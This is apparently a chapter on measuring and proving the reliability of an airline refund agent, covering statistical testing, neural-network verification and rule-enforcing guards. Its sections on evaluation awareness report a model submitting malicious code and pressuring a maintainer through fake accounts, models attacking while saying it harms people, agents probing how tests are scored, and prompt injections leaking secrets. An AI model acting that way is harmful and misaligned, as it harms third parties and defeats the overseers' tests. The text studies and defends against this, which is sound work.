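The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can throw away seven bad answers and keep the eighth, but the airline can't throw away wrong decisions it has given to customers. If eight customers have the same claim, pass^8 is the chance that all eight get the right decision.

The 66% figure assumes that the agent has a 95% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds at 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other five also averages 95% per run, but its pass^8 is 95%. A small drop from the average to pass^8 therefore suggests that the agent consistently fails on a few kinds of claim, which the airline could send to a clerk. A large drop suggests that the agent is erratic on claims it can handle, which is harder to fix.

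Testers can estimate pass^k from more than k runs by calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. A July 2026 safety evaluation shows how much a single run can miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of those runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

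That is 21% of the runs, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. A tester who picked one run at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With eight different runs, that chance would have fallen to about one in eight. The 21% rate applies to that unusual set-up and not to ordinary use of the model, but the same arithmetic applies to any test of an agent.

### Checking whether a new version is worse

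When the airline changes the prompt or the model, it needs to know whether the agent has become less reliable. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing tool that can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail".

To check one version against a minimum success rate, the tool calculates a Wilson interval. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The result is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100. After 200, the bottom of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

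To compare a new version with an old one, AgentAssay uses this rule:

- Fail: the drop in the success rate is at least as large as a minimum chosen by the developer, and chance alone would produce such a drop less than 5% of the time.
- Pass: the results show no statistically significant drop, and there were enough runs to have had a 90% chance of detecting a drop of the minimum size.
- Inconclusive: anything else.

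A pass allows the release, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. The requirement for enough runs is the best part of the rule, because without it a team could pass by hardly testing. But a clearly measured drop that is smaller than the minimum is always inconclusive, however many runs the team adds. With a minimum of ten percentage points, the refund agent could go from 1% wrong decisions to 3% without failing the test.

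A smaller minimum takes many more runs. For success rates p₁ and p₂, with d as the difference between them, the number of runs needed for each version is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each version. Bhardwaj gives a figure of about 100, which is roughly right for comparing one version with a fixed target but too low for comparing two measured versions. The airline needs about 2,530 runs of each version to detect wrong decisions doubling from 1% to 2%.

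AgentAssay uses a sequential test, a method from the 1940s, to reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Each success moves a running score a little towards a pass, and each failure moves it further towards a fail. In a test of whether the success rate is 90% or 80%, one failure cancels about six successes, and 20 successes in a row are enough to pass.

Bhardwaj tried the tool on five models and three kinds of task, in 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. The sequential test needed 22 runs where the fixed plan used 100, a saving of 78%. However, every run passed, so the sequential test stopped at about the same point each time. The experiment didn't include an agent that had become less reliable, which is what the tool is supposed to detect. Also, 22 clean runs support only a failure rate below 12.7%, while 100 support a rate below 3%. The sequential test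 therefore saves money if the airline wants to rule out a large drop in reliability, but it provides weaker evidence than the fixed plan.

The tool also reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its output was. It then tests whether the average fingerprint has changed. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for counting passes and failures. No pass rate fell, so these were differences in behaviour that had not been shown to be faults. The airline might learn from a fingerprint that a new model writes longer replies or calls the refund tool more often, but someone would then have to find out whether customers are worse off.

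Bhardwaj reports a saving of 100% from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones. This works for checking an old version against a new requirement, but it can't show how a new version behaves, as Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere. The test runs were also short, mostly between 100 and 150 tokens. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent on a leading model costs $5 to $15 per run, so 50 test cases with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

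AgentAssay can also hold back a release if the tests cover too little. Its five coverage measures include the order of an agent's actions and the limits of its tools, which coverage of a graph of agents and handovers leaves out:

- Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that the tests used.
- Path coverage is the number of different action sequences in the tests, divided by an estimate of how many exist.
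- State coverage rises towards 100% as the tests reach more distinct situations, at a rate that the developer has to calibrate.
- Boundary coverage is the share of the tools' parameter limits that the tests reached, such as a refund of exactly 300 euros.
- Model coverage is the share of the intended models that the developer tested.

The estimate for path coverage uses a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If many sequences have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. Suppose the tests produce 12 sequences, of which four appeared once and two appeared twice. The estimated total is 12 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 16, so estimated path coverage is 12/16, or 75%.

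The overall score is the geometric mean of the five, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. This stops a developer from hiding a complete gap behind good scores elsewhere. Bhardwaj expects higher coverage to find more faults but gives no fault data to support this, and neuron coverage once seemed just as plausible.

### Which old results survive a change

An old run is still good evidence about the current agent if the model is the same and everything it read would have been the same. The airline can apply this test to each change:

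| What changed | Results that still hold | Results to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests of the guard and harness with scripted replies, if the format of tool calls is the same | Every conversation test, for every sub-agent that uses the model |
| The refund agent's prompt | Tests of the guard, and conversations that never reached the refund agent | Refund conversations, including handovers back to other sub-agents |
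| The refund tool's description, or the results it returns | Tests of the guard, if its inputs are the same | Refund conversations |
| The refund tool's internal code only | Conversation tests, if the tool returns the same results | Tests of the tool and of its connection to the guard |

A change to the triage agent's prompt needs more care because it may change which customers reach the refund agent. The refund agent's old failure rate may then no longer apply, even though its instructions are the same.

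Test results from an old version of the agent are still useful as a baseline. In Bhardwaj's method, the airline can compare new runs with stored runs of the old version, so it pays to test only the new one. This is especially valuable with a hosted model, because the provider may have withdrawn the old model. The test cases and pass conditions must be the same for both versions.

A riskier shortcut is to count the old version's successes as initial evidence for the new version. AgentAssay offers this option, but its promised error rates hold only if the two versions' success rates differ by no more than half the drop the test is meant to detect. The airline can't assume this, because it is running the test to find out how much the rates differ.

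### When the runs don't resemble use

The 3/n rule assumes that runs are independent. Suppose testers send 30 messages ten times each, and the agent either always handles a given message correctly or never does. The repetitions then add no information, so if no run fails, the testers can claim only a failure rate below 9.5%, the bound for 30 runs. If the model were perfectly repeatable, 300 copies of one message would count as a single run. Bhardwaj adds that a provider may reuse a stored answer or update the model halfway through the tests.

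The airline should therefore test many different conversations before repeating any of them. Repeating a conversation still helps show whether a particular failure happens occasionally or every time.

The test conversations must also resemble real ones. A random sample from the airline's records is a good start, but it will contain few unusual cases. If one customer in 1,000 has a dispute with a former partner over who should receive a refund, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including even one. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence of how the agent handles these disputes, so testers should add a set of them and report its failure rate separately. Mixing many difficult cases into the random sample would give an overall failure rate that is accurate for neither typical customers nor those with difficult cases.

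A sample of ordinary customers cannot represent an attacker. Someone who finds a message that tricks the agent into paying can send it repeatedly, even if no honest customer would write it in a million conversations. Attackers can also repeat a message that rarely works. If it succeeds 1% of the time, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. This is the clean-record calculation in reverse, so a failure rate that testers would be pleased to demonstrate may not stop a persistent attacker. To protect against attackers, the airline needs guards that block such payments regardless of the model's output.

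### When the agent recognises a test

Repeated testing also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. The July incident at AISI gives reason to doubt this, because the model's reasoning included beliefs about the test. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

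In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published replays of the incident in October. They started at the point where the model was about to submit the code, and edited the summary of earlier work it relied on to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its tool calls. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

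After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but after 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three samples out of 25 (12%, with an interval from 4% to 30%). Asking an agent what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior. The airline's refund agent might explain the identity check perfectly and then skip it in a long conversation.

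Newer Claude models generally behaved better. Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays, but Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and two OpenAI models frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Claude models also showed more awareness that they might be in a test of their alignment, which generally led them not to attack. The researchers think this awareness may explain part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

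More replays alone wouldn't show how much of Opus 5.5's clean record comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising a test. With more clean replays, the 3/n rule would give a smaller upper bound on the failure rate, but only for situations that look to the model like a replay.

Anthropic has tried to measure this awareness using signals in its models' internal computations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), collects the figures. In 43% of automated audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, the signals connected awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair complaint, because correcting a measured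 failure rate requires knowing both.

Agents can also look for information about a test. In July 2026, some agents in an OpenAI evaluation took actions to learn how the evaluation was scored.

A failure in a test deserves more weight than a success. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated. The airline can also make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic names, booking codes and spelling mistakes, and by matching the length and messiness of real conversations.

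The airline should then compare the test results with real use. Suppose the agent made three mistakes in 3,000 test conversations, but staff find six in a random sample of 300 real ones. The failure rate is 0.1% in tests and 2% in use, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The staff can't tell from these numbers whether the agent recognised the tests or the testers chose easy cases. Either way, the airline should base its loss estimates on the 2%.

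## Proving properties of the neural network

Testing can provide evidence that the refund agent rarely fails, but it covers only a sample of what customers might write. A formal proof shows that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. The proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, so it is reliable for the real system only as far as that description is accurate.

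Two well-known programs show how much proof can achieve for ordinary software. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls all other programs. In 2009 its developers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code do what the kernel's specification requires. CompCert is a compiler whose developers proved that the code it generates behaves as the source program does. Such proofs still rest on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly.

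Aviation developers can replace some tests with proofs under RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* explains that developers can get credit for these proofs without first justifying them as an alternative method. If proofs replace the tests of individual functions, structural coverage no longer makes sense because there are no tests to measure. According to Military Embedded Systems, four additional objectives then apply, and Airbus and Dassault Aviation have shown that a mixture of proofs and reviews can meet them. These objectives concern whether the requirements are complete and whether the code does anything they don't mention. Developers still run some tests on the real hardware because a proof about code can't show that the processor works as described.

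The airline could use the same methods on its refund guard. The model is harder to verify, but it is a mathematical function, and researchers can prove some properties of such functions.

### Proving a bound for two neurons

In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of the network or find an input that violates it.

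Suppose a tiny network scores how much a refund claim differs from the airline's records. Its only input, d, is the amount claimed minus the amount paid, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, ReLU(d) and ReLU(−d), and the score is their sum. The airline wants to prove that the score never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method starts with the range of the input and calculates the range of each layer's output in turn. If d is between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output is between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, because −d is also between −1 and 1. Their sum is therefore between 0 and 2. This proves that the score never exceeds 2 for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range, but it doesn't prove that the score stays within the limit of 1.5.

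The score can't actually exceed 1, because d and −d are never both positive. The interval method loses this information by treating the neurons as independent. Splitting the range of d in two, which is called branching, recovers it:

| Range of d | First neuron | Second neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

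The score is at most 1 in each half, so it is at most 1 everywhere, and the verifier has proved the property.

In deeper networks, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* by replacing some tighter bounds with interval bounds in networks with 256 neurons per layer. This changed the final bounds by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by about 750 to 790 in a six-layer one.

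The tighter bounds came from CROWN, a method that uses straight lines to keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(d) never rises above the line (d + 1)/2, and ReLU(−d) never rises above (1 − d)/2. The sum of the two lines is an upper bound on the score:

(d + 1)/2 + (1 − d)/2 = 1

The d cancels out, so CROWN finds the true maximum without branching. In larger networks, the lines usually give somewhat loose bounds, and the best verifiers branch wherever the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds.

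Branching can take a very long time. Each neuron whose sum could be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 such neurons give about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good bounds can let a verifier rule out huge groups of these at once, but this isn't guaranteed. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a property is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but a method that quickly found the answer for every network would also quickly solve a large family of hard problems, and nobody knows whether such a method exists. NP-completeness doesn't prove that the time must grow exponentially, or show how hard a typical network is to verify.

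### From collision avoidance to image recognition

The best-known early success was with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as a left turn. One property is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

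In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier that could check such properties on networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Previous solvers split every ReLU into its two cases, which made the search grow exponentially (*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, 2018). Reluplex delayed each split until it was needed.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. They are now part of an annual competition in which verifiers receive the same networks, properties and time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

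The results below are for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. A question counts as settled if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters (learned numbers) | Inputs covered | Questions settled | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters | 4,000 | A region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Stated flight situations | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
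| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to every pixel | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny changes to every pixel | 160 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes on average |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard its properties are to prove. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably makes them easier to prove. The transformer properties are also harder than average, because their designers left out images that a simpler method could easily handle.

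Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This may not be a breakthrough, because the designers had also removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so the test was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT received penalties for ten results elsewhere. Eight of the 13 tools in the main competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once.

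A verifier's mistake matters more if its proof replaces a test. Rounding adds another risk, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the processor rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to output proofs that another program can check. NASA has investigated the same approach for tools that verify avionics software.

The text filters are the closest of these networks to the airline's problem. One is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies them. To define a property, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier had to show that the network gives every point in the box the same label. Two tools settled all 1,080 properties, proving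 only 418 and finding counterexamples to 662.

Some of those counterexamples may be points that no real sentence produces. The proofs have a similar weakness, since a new wording could fall outside the box. If the airline used such a filter for questions about dangerous goods, it could prove that the filter catches everything in a box around "Can I pack lithium batteries?" but not that every customer's question about batteries falls inside that box.

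### Transformers and language models

Large language models are transformers, which are harder to verify because they use attention, a step that relates words to each other. Attention multiplies two uncertain numbers together, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights.

Suppose two such numbers, q and k, each lie between −1 and 1. One valid upper bound for their product is q − k + 1. It is exact when both are 1, but when q is 1 and k is −1, the bound is 3 and the product is −1. The bound k − q + 1 is exact in that case but equals 3 when the signs are reversed. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, choose or blend the two bounds separately for each product. They tested this on ten small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, changing the numerical representation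 of one word at a time. For the six-layer models, they proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the previous method could. But they describe transformer verification as being at "a very early stage".

Researchers have also proved narrow facts about parts of language models. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved that part of a model picks the right closing quotation mark, single or double, in 1,280 fixed prompts. The model is the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For each prompt, the proof also covers every sufficiently small change to the numbers just before the output. Checking all the properties took 67 seconds. But Somani first had to alter the model, which included replacing some of its attention with short symbolic programs. On a similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, the extracted part was always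 right only when it included all 144 of the model's attention heads (its separate attention units).

*BlockCert* (2025) works with TinyLlama, which has about a billion parameters. It extracts copies of parts of the model, bounds each copy's error, and combines these bounds into one for the whole model. Some of the numbers come from running sample prompts, and the paper explicitly states that it does not offer a formal guarantee for all possible inputs of a real language model.

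### Two obstacles for the airline

Nobody can state most of the refund agent's requirements formally, which is the first obstacle to proving that it behaves well. For example, defining "do not mislead the customer" mathematically would mean specifying every reply that would mislead a particular customer, given what she already knows and what the airline's records contain. The inputs are just as hard to define. It is easy to specify a small range around each number in one example input, but such ranges can't describe "every message from a customer who missed her flight."

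Most of these proofs establish robustness, which means that the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Robustness is a poor substitute for correctness. If the agent wrongly refuses one customer, a robustness proof would show that it also refuses everyone whose message is similar enough. Sometimes a small change in the input should change the answer, as when a customer writes "I was not on the flight" instead of "I was on the flight."

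The other obstacle is size. Qwen3-235B, the model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, has 235 billion parameters, roughly 3 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. In a refund conversation, the model also runs once for each token it produces, and that token becomes part of the next input. A verifier would have to cover all the model's possible replies and all the customer's possible answers to them.

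Faster solvers could remove the size obstacle, and they may arrive sooner than past progress suggests. Two researchers used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the competition with no penalties. But even an instant verifier would need a property to check, so it wouldn't help the airline prove that its agent never misleads anyone.

The refund limit faces only the size obstacle. "The model never requests more than 300 euros" is a precise property, because the amount is a number in the tool call. A sufficiently powerful verifier might prove it for all conversations up to a certain length. The proof would apply to only one set of weights, so someone would have to repeat it whenever the provider changed the model, and for a hosted model only the provider could do so. The airline has little reason to want such a proof, because a guard can refuse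 any refund above the limit regardless of what the model requests. The same is probably true of most properties that can be stated precisely about a single tool call.

### Guarantees from random noise

For some questions, randomized smoothing avoids the problem of model size because it only requires running the model. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy, and takes the most common answer.

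Consider a picture of a stop sign. Suppose the model would answer "stop sign" for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common answer then stays the same for every picture within this distance of the original:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

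In practice, testers estimate p from a sample. Suppose the network's most common answer for a first batch of copies is "stop sign", and it gives the same answer for all 300 copies in a second batch. By the same calculation as for 300 clean test runs, p is at least 99% with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker could change one colour value by 0.58, or all 150,528 values in a VGG-16 picture by 0.0015 each, without changing the most common answer.

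This guarantee covers every picture within that distance, including those an attacker chooses. It applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model, and carries a 5% risk that the sample was misleading. The testers have to repeat the work for each new picture.

For text, the noise can be hidden words. Suppose the airline makes many copies of a customer's message, keeps each word with a probability of 20%, and has the triage agent choose a destination for each copy. If an attacker replaces two words, both are hidden in 0.8², or 64%, of the copies, so those copies don't change. The other 36% might go anywhere. If at least 90% of the original copies went to the refund agent, at least 54% still will, so the majority can't change. To have 95% confidence in the 90% figure, the airline can use an earlier batch to pick the likely destination, then check that 29 new copies all go there.

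This works for triage because the answer is one of a few labels. It is harder to use for replies to customers, since two good replies rarely have the same wording, so there may be no majority. The guarantee also doesn't show that the refund agent was the right destination. Hiding so many words may make the triage agent less accurate, because a 50-word message would keep only about ten words, and "refund" might not be one of them.

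## Proving limits on what the agent can do

Nobody can prove that the refund agent's model will request only proper refunds. But the airline can assume that the model might request anything, and prove that the harness blocks whatever the rules forbid. This proof covers a small amount of ordinary code, and it still holds if the model changes because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) start from this assumption in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, treating the agent as a component that "may attempt arbitrary actions".

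### A simple part that limits a complex one

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. An early version was the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, and a simple backup controller stands by. A monitor hands control to the backup before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, and the safety argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller behaves. ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, describes how to build and justify such a system.

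An aircraft needs the backup because it can't stop in mid-air. The airline's guard can refuse a refund with little harm, since a clerk can still pay it the next day. But if the guard wrongly blocks a seat change ten minutes before check-in closes, nobody can fix that later.

### How a guard reaches a decision

Each rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and an action to take if the condition holds. In one example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the harness asks the user to approve. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its own plan. The last option gives up any guarantee because the decision goes back to a model.

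In simulated household tasks, AgentSpec blocked every hazardous action, such as pouring water on a laptop. The result is less impressive because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, also prove that the guard applies its rules correctly. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For a refund, their design would work like this:

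1. The model writes an ordinary tool call, and the guard treats every value in it as unproven.
2. Harness code fetches the relevant facts from the airline's database and from a log of earlier events. Text in a message or a document never counts as evidence, so "your colleague already approved this" changes nothing.
3. The guard evaluates the rules. At least one rule must permit the call, every applicable requirement must hold, and no prohibition may apply. If a fact is missing, the guard refuses.
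4. If the guard allows the call, the harness records it and then runs the tool.
5. If the guard refuses, the model receives the name of the broken rule and a hint, and can try again.

The proof shows that the guard allows a call exactly when the rules, read as logical formulas, permit it. So no forbidden call can run, as long as the harness gives the guard true facts and sends every call through it.

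Some rules depend on where information came from. For example, a rule might let an agent email a summary of a public document, but not one that draws on both a confidential file and a document from a stranger. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a tool that keeps a graph of which messages and results could have influenced each action and checks rules against that graph using Datalog, a database query language. An agent whose prompt told it not to leak data sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials without FORGE, but never did so with it.

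*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from a company's written policy. A language model turns the policy's sentences into rules, which ordinary code then checks and enforces. Yu and colleagues, who work for the company Corners, compared NOMOS with Progent, which uses a model to write new permissions for each task.

The table gives results without and with each guard. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent reads.

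| Guard and test | Forbidden outcomes | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household tasks | up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| LEANGUARD, customer service (τ²-bench) | forbidden call in 2.0% of conversations → 0% | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| LEANGUARD, direct attacks, agent may only read | 57.9% of attacks → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| FORGE, attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark | 14.1% of attacks → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
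| NOMOS, AgentDojo's banking tasks | 46.5% of attacks → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Progent, the same banking tasks | 46.5% of attacks → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |

The guards did little harm to agents' success rates on customer service tasks. LEANGUARD lowered success by 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance. A version that refused calls without giving a reason lowered it by 3.8 points, which probably wasn't. Results also differed by domain, with success rising slightly on airline tasks but falling from 73.9% to 66.0% on retail ones. With three stronger models, FORGE raised success on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, perhaps because a refusal gives the agent a chance to correct a mistake that would have made it fail the task.

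Protection against attacks blocks more legitimate work. LEANGUARD's result with read-only permission is an extreme case, because an airline agent that cannot issue refunds prevents refund fraud but also blocks legitimate refunds. Where ordinary tasks rarely needed to change anything, as in telecom, the guard cut successful direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of ordinary work. Yu and colleagues found that most of the work lost under NOMOS came from legitimate tasks that look like attacks. If a customer asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number appears only in that file, where an attacker would also put one, so NOMOS refuses the payment.

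CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) prevents untrusted data from changing the agent's plan and restricts where that data can go. According to Yu et al., it lowered task success by 3 to 32 points, depending on the model.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Proving that the guard follows its rules is of little use if the rules are wrong. In NOMOS, the model turned a retail policy's sentence about authenticating the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have succeeded. Of 79 candidate rules from the airline policy, 29 (37%) had structural defects like this, as did 7 of 53 (13%) from the retail policy. Simple checks found these defects, for example by testing whether a rule blocks the only tool that can satisfy it or depends on a value that the tool call doesn't contain.

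A rule can pass these checks and still mean the opposite of the policy. A telecom policy required staff to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. The airline could do the same with its clerks' records.

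Companies can also write rules in an existing policy language. Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, is the best-known example with a verified core. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by someone on something, with optional conditions, and a validator checks every name against a list of what exists in the application (*AutoCedar*, 2026). *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which one component drafts Cedar rules from an agent's instructions and others criticise them.

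The verification of Cedar has a gap, however. Its developers proved properties of a Lean model of the language, but a separate Rust program makes the decisions, and they check that the two agree only by testing them on random inputs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) avoids this gap by generating the enforcement code from the specification, but its language is less expressive. LEANGUARD avoids it by running the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about. For the airline, the gap would be a small risk compared with a badly translated policy.

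### The refund limit, done properly

Suppose engineers prove that the guard never allows a payment above 300 euros. The proof is correct but doesn't protect the airline, because two payments of 200 euros make 400. The limit applies to the booking, so the guard has to add up its refunds. Even then, it can fail if two requests arrive at almost the same time:

| Event | Guard that only checks | Guard that checks and reserves |
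|---|---|---|
| Request for 200 euros | Finds 0 paid, allows it | Finds 0 paid, reserves 200, allows it |
| Another request for 200, before the payment appears in the records | Finds 0 paid, allows it | Finds 200 reserved, refuses |
| Final total | 400 euros | 200 euros |

It is easy to make the mistake of checking a budget before calling a model but recording the cost only afterwards. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which LLM agents overran a budget, mostly for spending on running models. One of its test programs deliberately reproduces the mistake with three sub-agents that share a budget.

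The remedy is to reserve money before spending it, which *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces to a database method from 1986. Let P be the total already paid on a booking and R the total reserved for payments in progress. The corrected property is that P + R never exceeds 300. Only four things can happen to a request for an amount a:

- The guard allows it if a is positive and P + R + a is at most 300, and adds a to R in the same indivisible step. The sum is still at most 300.
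- The payment succeeds, and a moves from R to P. The sum stays the same.
- The payment definitely fails, and the guard subtracts a from R. The sum falls.
- No answer arrives, and nothing changes.

P + R starts at zero and no step can take it above 300, so it stays within the limit regardless of how many requests arrive or in what order. P and R together include every payment that has been made or could still be made. The customer therefore can't receive more than 300 euros on the booking, whatever the model writes.

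The proof depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- Two requests on the same booking can't go through the check at once. A lock or a database transaction can ensure this.
- The payment provider pays each approved request at most once, and never more than the approved amount. If it may exceed the amount by a tolerance, perhaps for currency conversion, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires the reservation to include the tolerance.
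- The guard releases a reservation only when the payment can no longer happen.
- The records survive a crash. If engineers restore yesterday's backup, the guard forgets today's refunds.
- Every refund on the booking goes through the guard.

The condition that a is positive also matters, because without it a request for −200 euros would allow a later one for 500. *APEX* (2026), which gives a similar guarantee for agents that pay for online services, also assumes that no cost is negative.

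Keeping a reservation when no answer arrives is the safe choice, and LEANGUARD does this too, but it can delay valid payments. If a payment of 200 euros times out, a customer with a valid claim for another 150 euros has to wait until someone finds out whether the first payment went through.

Payments in progress also matter when staff switch the agent off. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel company whose agent requests a 200-dollar hotel payment. When no reply comes, the company pauses the agent, but the payment may still go through minutes later. To close its books, the company must stop accepting new payments, wait until each earlier one has finished or become impossible, and get a true account of what happened to each. Nandi and colleagues proved in Lean that these steps are enough. They then removed eight of the proof's premises, one at a time, and Lean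 rejected the altered proof every time, so none of the eight was redundant.

Their proof covers a mathematical model of a payment service, which they also built in Python. Tests in which several programs used the service at once exposed a fault. The payment provider's answers could arrive out of order, so the service recorded contradictory results. They fixed the fault, but the airline should expect similar ones and keep testing its guard under load even after proving it correct.

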